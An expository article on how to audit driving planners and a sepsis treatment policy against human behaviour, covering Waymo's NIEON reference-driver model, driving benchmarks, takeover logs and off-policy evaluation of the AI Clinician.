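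Most recorded driving is too easy to reveal differences between planners. A program that kept the car's speed and direction constant averaged 79% on the unfiltered scenes, compared with 91% for the human drivers. The benchmark therefore drops scenes where that program scored above 80%, which cut the program's average to 22%. It also drops scenes where the human driver scored below 80%, mainly to remove labeling errors.

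Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results to see which kind of score predicts driving in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short simulated routes. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the planners in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. Smaller displacement from the recorded path is supposed to be better, so a good displacement measure would correlate with the driving score at close to −1. Wang and colleagues report −0.36 across seven planners, which could easily be chance (p = 0.43), but the seven pairs of figures they list give an even weaker correlation of about −0.14. For NAVSIM's score, the correlation was 0.90 across eight planners (p = 0.002).

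These samples are very small. A rough 95% interval around −0.36 runs from about −0.9 to 0.6, and the one around 0.90 runs from about 0.5 to almost 1, so displacement could be a good predictor, or NAVSIM's score could be only a moderate one. Only three planners appear in both groups, and the two groups' driving scores come from different scoring protocols. NAVSIM's score ranks those three planners correctly and displacement ranks them in exactly the reverse order, which favors NAVSIM.

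SafeDrive scored best of the eight planners on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision. It came third on NAVSIM's score but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to caution, since Bench2Drive penalizes driving too slowly. Progress was the best single predictor of the driving score, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for collision avoidance. The lower figure doesn't show that collisions are unimportant, because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance, leaving little variation to correlate with the driving score.

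Resemblance to human driving may still be useful for comparing versions of one planner. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Waymo researchers, who found that open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as they scaled up a single design. The pattern did not hold across different designs.

### Marks for following the recorded path

Closed-loop scores can also depend partly on resemblance to the human driver. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested their own rule-based controller in 150 simulated scenes from Waymo's public recordings. They scored it on 25 rules, two of which required it to stay within a few meters of the recorded car's position. A replay of the human's path gets 100% on those two by definition, however well or badly the human drove.

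Hajieghrary and colleagues' controller scored 10.1 percentage points below the human driver on those two rules, and 0.04 points below on 16 rules about safety and traffic law. On all 25 rules combined, it did worse than the human in 44 scenes and better in 32. On those 16 rules alone, it did worse in 30 scenes and better in 34.

Their complaint applies to rule sets that mix the two kinds of rule, as their own does. They checked nuPlan's closed-loop score and found no such rule in it. The controller also used the recorded path as a weak guide, so it probably stayed closer to the human driver than a fully independent planner would have.

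However, distance from the human's path did help locate faults. In the average of 0.04, gains on other rules offset some real faults, including drops of 2.9 points on a rule against driving on non-traversable surfaces and 2.3 points on the speed limit. The three largest drops averaged 4.8 points in the half of the scenes where the controller strayed furthest from the recorded path, and zero in the other half. An auditor shouldn't fail a planner for straying from the recording, but could use the distance to decide which scenes to inspect first.

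The human drivers didn't always satisfy the rules either. They met the rule on side clearance only 55% of the time, which suggests that the rule is too strict. Wang and colleagues describe a later version of NAVSIM that prevents this kind of false alarm by not penalizing the planner for breaking a rule in a scene where the human also broke it. But this would also excuse the planner where the human drove badly.

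### Planners trained without demonstrations

Recordings of human drivers are more independent evidence about a planner that never learned from human driving. *DriveZero* (2026), from Xiaomi's electric-car division, describes one such planner, DriveRL. It learned by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for reaching its goal and for safety, legality and comfort. No human path served as a target, but the independence is incomplete because recordings supplied the starting scenes and the goals.

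DriveRL has overtaken the rule-based planners that led in 2023. On the 1,118 scenarios that Dauner and colleagues used, it scored 95.2 in replayed traffic and 94.3 in reactive traffic, compared with 92.8 and 92.1 for PDM-Closed. On the hard scenes with reactive traffic, DriveRL scored 89.2 and PDM-Closed 75.2. The IDM again controlled the reactive traffic, and it had also controlled much of the traffic in DriveRL's training. *DriveZero* acknowledges that nuPlan does not reward more natural interaction with other drivers. Peng and colleagues' traffic would be a harder test.

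DriveRL also outscored the human's recorded path in every nuPlan test. It led by 14 points on the 1,118 scenarios in reactive traffic, but that traffic, which is simulated with IDM, puts a replayed path at a disadvantage. The comparison is fairer in replayed traffic, where DriveRL led by 1.6 points.

On NAVSIM, DriveRL scored 95.8 overall and the human drivers 94.8. Its advantage came from progress, where it scored 91.5 to their 87.5. On collisions it scored 99.8 and the humans 100, but the comparison can't show who is safer, because the benchmark had already dropped every scene where the human scored below 80%, including any where the human caused a collision. The scores do show that a planner can beat the human drivers overall by gaining on progress while losing a little on safety, which an auditor who looked only at the total would miss.

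### Takeovers by human drivers

Ordinary recordings contain the situations that careful people get into, but a planner's errors can compound and take the car into others. When a person supervising a self-driving car takes the controls, the car's log contains a demonstration that starts from a situation the car itself reached. Takeovers therefore provide some of the demonstrations that ordinary recordings lack, including recoveries that nobody would have staged.

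*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each log covers the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after the takeover. About 36% of the raw logs involved navigation, such as failing to make a turn, 34% involved lane changes and 22% involved avoiding obstacles.

Drivers sometimes take over when the car's plan was reasonable, and an auditor who treats such a takeover as proof of a fault raises a false alarm. Drivers also sometimes take over too late. If the car fails to slow for a pedestrian and the driver brakes hard at the last second, the log records an emergency stop, but the auditor needs an example of slowing down early enough to avoid one.

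Ren and colleagues used the takeovers to retrain the car's driving model, so their results are indirect evidence about audits. They first trained a model to copy the unaltered logs. For their own method, they generated alternatives to each recorded path, some by starting the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier and others by varying the car's own plans. A second network scored the alternatives. The researchers replaced the recorded path only in the 6 seconds before a takeover, and only where an alternative scored clearly higher, which was about a third of the time.

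The test simulated 587 scenes reconstructed from held-out takeovers. The original model succeeded in 70.9% of them, the model that copied the logs in 75.3%, and the model trained on the corrected paths in 81.6%. Copying the logs made the car slightly worse at handling vehicles that cut in, with success falling from 86.9% to 84.9%. Correcting the timing also has risks, since some of the earlier maneuvers would have taken the car off the road. Replacing the recorded path far more often, in 78% of cases, gave a lower success rate than replacing it selectively.

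The original model's 70.9% matters most for an audit. People had taken over in every scene, yet the deployed model got through most of them in simulation without failing. Some of the takeovers were probably unnecessary. But the simulation's automatic checks mainly covered collisions with road users, obstacles and curbs, so a car that missed its turn could pass. The surrounding traffic also repeated its recorded movements, which could hide a conflict or create one. An auditor would have to watch a sample of the scenes to find out which explanation applies.

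Takeover logs also leave out any fault the driver didn't notice or chose to tolerate. The auditor can count the absence of a takeover as approval only if the driver was paying attention and had time to act. Once a company retrains its model on a set of takeovers, as Ren and colleagues did, those takeovers are no longer an independent check on the new version.

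## Waymo's cars compared with a model of an attentive human driver

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel to take over and demonstrate what the car should have done. Ordinary recordings of human driving contain too few emergencies to help much. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a Waymo study that Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues first released in 2022, cites an estimate that US drivers have a police-reported collision about once every half a million miles. If the nuPlan drivers averaged 20 mph, their 1,282 hours of driving cover about 26,000 miles, with about a 5% chance of including even one such collision.

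Waymo therefore compares its system with NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), a computer model of a driver who is sober, alert and already looking at the danger. It runs both through the same simulated emergency and compares the outcomes. Like the reference policies for traffic and insulin, the model produces a response even in situations missing from the data used to build it.

### When the clock starts

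*Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains why the simplest driver model, with a fixed reaction time, fails. In experiments where the car ahead brakes, average response times range from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and differences in how closely people were following explain 88% of that variation. It is also unclear when to start measuring the reaction time. A driver approaching a red light expects the car ahead to brake, so its brake lights don't call for an emergency response. A driver on a main road may see a car on a side road long before it fails to give way.

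Engström and colleagues start the clock when events begin to contradict the driver's expectations. For each type of conflict, Waymo defines an initial expectation (the car on the side road will stop) and a surprising alternative (it will pull out). A person then follows written rules to mark when the surprising event begins, T₁, and when it ends, T₂. The time between them, called the ramp-up time, reflects how quickly the evidence builds up. The model's response time is a straight-line function of it:

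response time = a + b · (T₂ − T₁)

Engström and colleagues fitted this line to rear-end crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, a large US study that recorded people's everyday driving. Waymo has since used other recordings to fit lines for other types of conflict. With invented values of 0.4 seconds for a and 0.8 for b, the response time is 0.8 seconds for an event that unfolds in half a second and 2 seconds for one that takes 2 seconds. Real drivers' response times vary, but NIEON uses a single response time for each event.

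After that delay, the model brakes, reaching a maximum deceleration of 8.3 m/s² in just under 0.3 seconds. It can also swerve toward a point 4 meters to one side. Waymo took the limits on braking and sideways movement from human crashes and near-crashes. The simulator runs braking alone, braking with a swerve left, and braking with a swerve right, and keeps whichever works best. A human driver has to choose without knowing the outcome, so this makes NIEON a stricter standard.

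### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues tested both drivers on real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs a robotaxi service. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 crashes from 2008 to 2017 without knowing that Waymo would use the results. Scanlon and colleagues then excluded heavy vehicles, faster roads and other unsuitable cases, and simulated the Waymo system in place of 91 of the people involved.

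Fifty-two of those people had made the first surprising move, and the system avoided all 52 crashes by not making that move. The other 39 had been responding to someone else. In 3 of these cases another vehicle hit the car from behind, and in 20 the system avoided a crash without any urgent maneuver. In the remaining 16 it had to brake or swerve hard, and NIEON was tested from the same position and speed.

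| | Waymo system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided, all conflicts (16) | 12 | 10 |
| Pedestrian, cyclist and head-on conflicts (7) | 7 | 7 |
| Intersection conflicts (9) | 5 | 3 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions could easily be due to chance. The injury estimates are somewhat stronger evidence, because the Waymo system had the lower risk in all six cases where NIEON crashed. In each case a vehicle turned left across the car's path, and in three NIEON had not begun to brake or steer before the impact. Scanlon and colleagues attribute the system's advantage mainly to its faster responses.

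### The test before launch

Sixteen conflicts are too few to approve a robotaxi service. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the much larger test that Waymo ran before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The test had more than 13,000 scenarios, nearly half of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist.

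The scenarios come from police crash databases, recordings of human near-crashes, Waymo's own driving logs and engineers' knowledge of the system. Testers act out many of them on a closed track, using mannequins where a real pedestrian would be in danger, and record what the car's sensors detect. The simulator then runs new software on the recorded data, sometimes with another road user's speed or position changed to make the conflict more urgent. For scenarios too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as high-speed conflicts, the simulator also generates the sensor data. Before each launch, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on the track to check that the simulator doesn't underestimate collisions.

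Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict, and also into two broad groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. To pass, the system must not have more collisions than NIEON in any group, or more collisions with a substantial risk of serious injury. "Substantial" means an estimated risk of at least 10% for an adult pedestrian and at least 1.5% for a child. Kusano and colleagues report that the system passed, but not how many collisions it or NIEON had.

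A system can pass this test and still do worse than NIEON in individual scenarios. For example, it could hit 20 pedestrians whom NIEON avoids but have the same group total because it avoids 20 others whom NIEON hits. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to require a system to outperform NIEON in every scenario, partly because NIEON is always scored on the best of its three maneuvers. An auditor could still inspect the 20 scenarios where only the system hit the pedestrian for a common cause.

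Waymo also checked the scenarios against its road tests. It reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over, and found that the scenario collection did not cover 106 of them. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking spot or driveway in an unusual way. Waymo added scenarios to fill the gaps, but the review could reveal only gaps in situations that its test drivers had encountered.

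### Who decides how attentive the driver is

Waymo chooses the value of *a*, and lowering it has much the same effect as comparing the car with quicker human drivers. Kusano and colleagues explain that Waymo uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes that part of the test harder. At 25 mph, responding 0.2 seconds sooner gives a car an extra 2.2 meters to brake. The choice of *a* can therefore determine whether a system passes, and it depends on how much risk is acceptable as well as on how people drive.

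The result also depends on the human judgments behind T₁ and T₂. If the people marking the events put T₁ slightly too late, NIEON will respond late and the test will be easier to pass. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) proposes a way to measure surprise automatically. A trained model predicts where each road user will be, and the simplest of the paper's measures is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, an event with a 50% probability scores 0.7 and one with a 1% probability scores 4.6. Measuring surprise this way would make the timing more consistent, but the standard would then depend on a prediction model that Waymo also built.

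None of this shows that Waymo made the test easy. No real driver always watches the road, and NIEON removed most of the injury risk in conflicts taken from fatal crashes. But an outside auditor would need the values of *a*, the marking rules and the scenarios to measure how much the result depends on them.

Outsiders can also design the whole test, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They used simulation and a University of Michigan test track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate.

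### A child near a school

NIEON's biggest weakness as an audit standard is that it takes over at the Waymo system's speed and position, so if the system approached too fast, NIEON does too. In one of the Chandler crashes, NIEON had a higher injury risk than the original human driver, who had been going slightly slower than the Waymo system.

In January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to a preliminary report by US accident investigators, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child had left a car in a queue and moved quickly into the road between stopped vehicles. The Waymo car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and the child reported minor injuries. In a statement quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside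 Elementary School*, Waymo said its model predicted that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The model was presumably NIEON, since Waymo had not yet announced NIEON's successor.

Small changes in response time or approach speed have a large effect on impact speed. With NIEON's braking, a driver who approaches at 17 mph and hits the child at 6 mph would have hit at 14 mph by responding a quarter of a second later. If the model takes one second to respond and hits at 14 mph, it would have hit at about 7 mph had it approached at 15 mph instead of 17 and the child appeared at the same distance.

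The speed limit at the site was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Its investigation will consider whether the car was cautious enough, according to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026). A comparison that starts both drivers at 17 mph cannot settle that question.

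### A model that also crashes like a human

A newer model covers more of what a driver does. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) simulates a driver who repeatedly predicts where another vehicle might go, at first favoring paths that obey the traffic rules. Surprise accumulates as the driver's current plan comes to look worse. Once it passes a threshold, the driver makes a new plan, weighing the risk of a collision against harsh braking, lost speed and leaving the lane. This simulated driver can change plans several times, while NIEON carries out one maneuver.

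Researchers adjusted the model by hand to fit human behavior when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car crosses the center line. Then they tested it, without further adjustment, on a car that turns right into the driver's path at an intersection. The human data came from a driving simulator, with 26 people in each of two versions of the scenario. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human medians. Both the model and the people usually avoided the collision in the easier version and often crashed in the harder one. This is good evidence that the model can extrapolate, though only to another conflict with a single car.

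But a realistic human model can be a lenient standard. When the oncoming car headed straight for the driver, most people in the simulator crashed, and so did the model in 82% of its runs. When the model could evaluate ten times as many plans, its crash rate fell to 52%. A car that crashed four times out of five in that scenario would match the human-like model, but few people would call that the intended behavior.

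Waymo (2026) announced in June that it uses this approach, under the name ReD (Reference Driver), to assess its cars. It describes ReD as a benchmark of careful, competent driving that can also represent slowing down before a conflict begins. That could correct NIEON's main weakness, but in all three published tests the conflict begins when another vehicle moves unexpectedly. Schumann and colleagues also say that the model needs further work to represent how drivers notice a pedestrian stepping into the road from the side. These tests therefore provide little evidence about how an attentive driver would have approached the school in Santa Monica.

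### The competent and careful driver in regulation

Regulators use driver models in a similar way. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems at speeds up to 130 km/h. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) explains that the regulation requires these systems to minimize risks at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The regulation offers two models of that driver. One uses a reaction time and draws on emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers. The other, the fuzzy safety model, uses graded judgments of risk.

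Simulations vary the speeds and distances when another car cuts in, pulls out of the lane or brakes, to find which collisions the model driver can avoid. Testers use the results as a guide to which collisions the automated system should avoid. In both models, the driver only brakes, which is a reasonable simplification for staying in lane on a highway but would leave out many of the driver's options on a city street.

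Wang, Guo and colleagues interpret "careful" as recognizing risk in time and "competent" as handling a critical situation skillfully. NIEON models competence in an emergency, but the system under audit has to supply most of the care. Wang and colleagues also warn that holding cars to an overcautious model would make them impractically slow.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the idea to automated driving in general. It requires the government to write safety principles intended to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act does not specify a model of such a driver, so someone still has to decide how quickly such a driver reacts and how fast they drive past a school.

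### Crash rates on the road

Once cars are in service, an auditor can also count their crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes a 2024 comparison by Kusano and other researchers, which found that over 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury per mile than the human benchmark, and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. A 2025 follow-up extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury.

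In the Chandler simulations of 16 conflicts from fatal crashes, the Waymo system collided in four (25%), all at intersections, and NIEON collided in six (37.5%). The four intersection collisions can be consistent with the result on the road, because the simulations start only once a conflict has begun. A crash rate also reflects the collisions a car prevents by obeying traffic lights and slowing down early. If a system that collided in 25% of its conflicts got into conflicts 1.5 times as often as an attentive human who collided in 37.5%, the two would crash equally often.

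A car can have a lower crash rate than human drivers without driving as well as an attentive person, because the human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The comparison also depends on whether both groups drove on similar roads and how completely each group's crashes are reported. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* points out that such studies are possible only for companies that publish their mileage. And an overall rate can hide a fault that appears only in rare situations, such as driving past a school at drop-off time.

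Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure this way. Wang, Guo and colleagues cite a calculation, based on German accident statistics, that a car would have to drive 6.62 billion test kilometers to show that it was about twice as safe as human drivers with respect to fatal accidents. That is about 4.1 billion miles, or roughly 20 times the 200 million driverless miles Waymo's cars had driven by February 2026.

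## A sepsis treatment policy tested on doctors' records

Deaths are far more common in intensive care than on the road, so the records of a few thousand patients contain enough deaths to compare treatments. A common cause of these deaths is sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Sepsis often lowers blood pressure, which doctors treat with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Doctors disagree about how much of each to give and when to start.

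In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a policy called the AI Clinician to choose these doses. They used records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, with 48 variables per patient covering up to 72 hours. They divided each record into 4-hour steps and used a clustering algorithm to sort the patients' conditions into 750 states. Each drug had five dose levels, one for no drug and four that split the nonzero doses into quarters, so the policy chose among 25 combinations.

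The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. In 80% of the Boston records, Komorowski and colleagues counted how often each action in each state led to each other state, leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times. They calculated which policy would earn the most reward if those frequencies held. They did this with 500 clusterings and used the other 20% of the records to choose the best policy. They then tested that policy on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals, where the reward depended on whether the patient survived the hospital stay.

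Komorowski and colleagues estimated the policy's average reward on those admissions at 84.5 and the doctors' at 56.9. The policy gave less fluid than the doctors and used vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. The researchers concluded that its treatments were, on average, reliably better. But an average reward of 84.5 implies that fewer than 8% of the patients would have died, whereas 16.4% did. A benefit that large would be surprising because, as the researchers note, every new treatment tried over the previous 10 to 15 years had failed to reduce sepsis deaths.

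The earlier audits used demonstrations as evidence of what people want. Here the aim is fairly clear, and the records show which patients survived, so a doctor's choice is evidence about a dose's effects, and the policy isn't at fault just for choosing differently. But the policy learned from doctors' records, and although it was tested on different patients, their records had many of the same gaps.

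### Reweighting the doctors' records

Trying an unproven policy on patients could harm them, so an auditor can use *importance sampling* to estimate its results from the records of patients whose doctors happened to do what it recommends. Suppose doctors give a high dose to 20 of 100 patients in the same state, and the policy always recommends the high dose for that state. The auditor ignores the other 80 patients and counts each of the 20 five times, so they stand in for all 100. If 15 of the 20 survive, the estimated survival rate is 75%.

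When treatment involves several decisions, the auditor multiplies the ratios to get the weight of each record:

w = ∏ π_e(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π_e is the probability that the policy under audit would take the recorded action at step t, and π_b is the probability that the doctors would, which the auditor estimates from the records. The basic estimate is the average of w times the reward. It requires *overlap*, meaning that doctors must sometimes take any action the policy might take. Otherwise there are no records to reweight. (The chi-squared bound has the same requirement and also depends on a ratio of frequencies.)

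If the policy is deterministic, a single disagreement with the doctors reduces a record's weight to zero. Suppose the policy agrees with them half the time, independently at each step, over 15 decisions. Then about one record in 33,000 (1 in 2¹⁵) would match throughout. The auditor would probably find no match among the 3,417 Boston patients held back for testing, and might find two or three among the 79,073 admissions elsewhere, each with a weight of about 33,000. One record in 16 would match for patients with only four decisions, so most of the usable evidence comes from short stays.

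Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy for the test. It took the recommended action 99% of the time and the other 24 actions a total of 1% of the time. Every record then has some weight, but if the 1% is shared equally, one disagreement still makes a record count about 2,400 times less than an otherwise similar one that matches. They also used *weighted* importance sampling, which in its simplest form divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

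estimate = Σ wR / Σ w

This keeps the estimate between −100 and 100, at the cost of some bias.

### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. A common formula for it is (Σw)² / Σw². If 99 records have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4, and one patient's record carries about half of the total weight.

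Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured how serious this problem is for sepsis. They wrote the paper before the AI Clinician was published, and three of the AI Clinician's creators, including Komorowski, were co-authors. They trained their own policy on the same Boston database, again with 750 states, and found that an average of 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a nonzero weight. If 5 of those 25 had died, a 95% interval for the death rate would run from about 9% to 39%. The 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the treatment at every step for only 167 patients.

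Under one version of weighted importance sampling, never treating anyone seemed to be the best policy. Only the records of patients who received neither drug match that policy, and those patients were less ill to begin with.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out the same pattern in the AI Clinician's published results. In most of the 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the AI Clinician could not have benefited this way, because it gives more vasopressor than the doctors do. This is a fair answer about untreated patients, but they accept that the estimator can rank a dangerous policy above the doctors,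 and they don't rule out that the patients who matched the AI Clinician were unusual in some other way.

Komorowski and colleagues also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors chose the action the policy recommends more than 5% of the time. That is evidence of overlap for single decisions, but not for whole courses of treatment. If doctors choose the recommended action 5% of the time, they will choose it three times in a row in only one case in 8,000.

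Jeter and colleagues also thought it unfair that when a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but hardly counts against a policy that would have treated the patient differently. Komorowski and colleagues replied that when the doctors and the policy disagree, little can be inferred about either, regardless of which was right. If so, many of the hardest cases should again be recorded as "not checked".

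### Reasons missing from the records

Doctors can see things that the records leave out. Suppose 100 patients are in the same recorded state, but half look worse to the doctor at the bedside. The doctor gives most of that half a high dose, which lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points for any patient who receives it.

| Patients | Deaths with high dose | Deaths with low dose |
|---|---|---|
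| Look worse | 16 of 40 (40%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Look better | 1 of 10 (10%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All | 17 of 50 (34%) | 13 of 50 (26%) |

An auditor who has only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the high dose kills people. Importance sampling does not correct the error, because it weights each record by how often doctors choose a dose in the recorded state. More records would make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. Statisticians call this problem *confounding*, and an auditor cannot rule it out from the data alone.

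The missing information can be ordinary. A 2021 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis*, gives the example of fluid loss that no one can record. Without this data, a system may recommend more fluid when the doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

Gottesman and colleagues found that their trained policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively, and many had died. The records contained almost no cases where such patients were left untreated, so the algorithm rated that option above treatments with known bad outcomes.

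Grouping the data can also discard a recorded reason for a treatment. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. Jeter and colleagues explain that within one 4-hour step, a patient's blood pressure can plummet and then recover after a vasopressor, so the summary may show a vasopressor given to someone with normal blood pressure.

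In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) tested the effect of such steps in a simulator with 30 virtual diabetes patients. Every policy they trained on 4-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician that had produced the data. Yet a retrospective evaluation on data grouped into 2-hour or 4-hour steps predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. This is indirect evidence about the AI Clinician, since the disease and evaluation method were different, but it shows that a test on held-out records can miss a fault that researchers introduced when preparing the data.

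### Mortality plots that flatter bad policies

The AI Clinician's other main evidence was a pair of plots, one for each drug. They show the death rate against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Both are roughly U-shaped, with the lowest death rate where the difference is zero, so patients seem to do best when their doctors agree with the policy.

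Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plots for their own policy, for one that picks doses at random, and for one that never treats anyone. All three had the U shape, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. For the policy that never treats, the difference is the dose the patient received, and sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often. The other policies look similar because most dose levels are close to zero on the scale of the plot, so only a recommendation of the highest level differs visibly from recommending nothing.

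Jeter and colleagues noted that the fluid plots for the two groups of hospitals also disagreed. In the Boston data, patients who received 1.2 liters less than recommended had nearly double the death rate, while in the other hospitals the same shortfall made no difference. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the Boston test set was small and noisy. They acknowledged a flaw in the plots, which average the differences over a patient's stay, so that a liter too much followed by a liter too little counts as perfect agreement, and they published new plots based on the total size of the differences. For a policy of no treatment, though, that total is the total dose, so the new plots are open to the same objection.

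### Checking the doses against safety rules

Auditors can also check recommended doses for obvious danger without estimating who would have survived. Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the AI Clinician and showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the usual target for much of 15 hours while the policy recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, and that one hand-picked, unusual case proves nothing about their own model. They added that their system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

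Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), some of whom had created the AI Clinician, ran a more systematic check in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazardous choices, then counted how often the doctors and the policy each made them.

| Hazardous choice | Decisions where it could arise | How often doctors made it |
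|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite very low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid, despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The AI Clinician made three of these four choices significantly less often than the doctors did. The difference for the other, the third in the table, was not significant. Across all four, the doctors made 21,489 hazardous choices and the policy made 20,079. This is evidence against the worry that the policy often makes plainly dangerous choices, but it covers only these four kinds.

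The doctors' high rates of hazardous choices probably include false alarms. Festor and colleagues found that doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, perhaps because they had decided to tolerate it. Doctors may also keep blood pressure high on purpose after some kinds of brain hemorrhage, and the records probably include some dying patients whom doctors had stopped trying to save. If many of these choices were deliberate and right, a policy that makes fewer of them is not necessarily better.

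Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a penalty for the four hazards, which reduced its hazardous choices to 18,929. Because the training targeted the same rules as the test, the reduction is weak evidence that the policy is safer in general. They also estimated the average reward from past records again, and got 99.5 for the original policy and 0 for the doctors. If the scale still runs from −100 to 100, these estimates imply that almost no patients would die under the policy and about half would die under the doctors. By comparison, 18.9% of the Boston patients in the 2018 study died within 90 days.

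Another approach is to have clinicians examine a policy's surprising recommendations, as *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) proposes for sepsis. This helps an auditor because a clinician may see a reason for a recommendation, or see that it has none, in cases that no rule covers.

### Vasopressin, and tests at the bedside

A more recent policy makes a much simpler decision. Patients with septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may later add vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained a policy to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They trained it on records of 3,608 patients in California and tested it on records of 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals.

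The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of those patients, while the doctors gave it to 31%. Weighted importance sampling again favored the policy. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, Kalimouttou and colleagues found that the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when the doctors' decisions matched the policy's. For a patient with a 40% risk of death, that would mean a risk of about 35%.

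This is a more believable benefit than the AI Clinician's, and having two options instead of 25 makes matching records easier to find. But for at least 56% of the patients, the doctors and the policy still differed on whether to give the drug at all. The policy also didn't account for the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, either of which could affect both the treatment and the outcome.

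The *E-value* measures how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. *ABC'S of AI*, a 2026 guide for clinicians that uses this study as its example, illustrates the measure with a value of 1.46. The standard formula gives the same value for a 19% reduction in the odds of a common outcome. A hidden factor could therefore explain away the whole result if it were linked to both the treatment and the risk of death by a factor of about 1.5, beyond everything the study adjusted for. A doctor's impression of how ill a patient looks could plausibly be linked that strongly to both.

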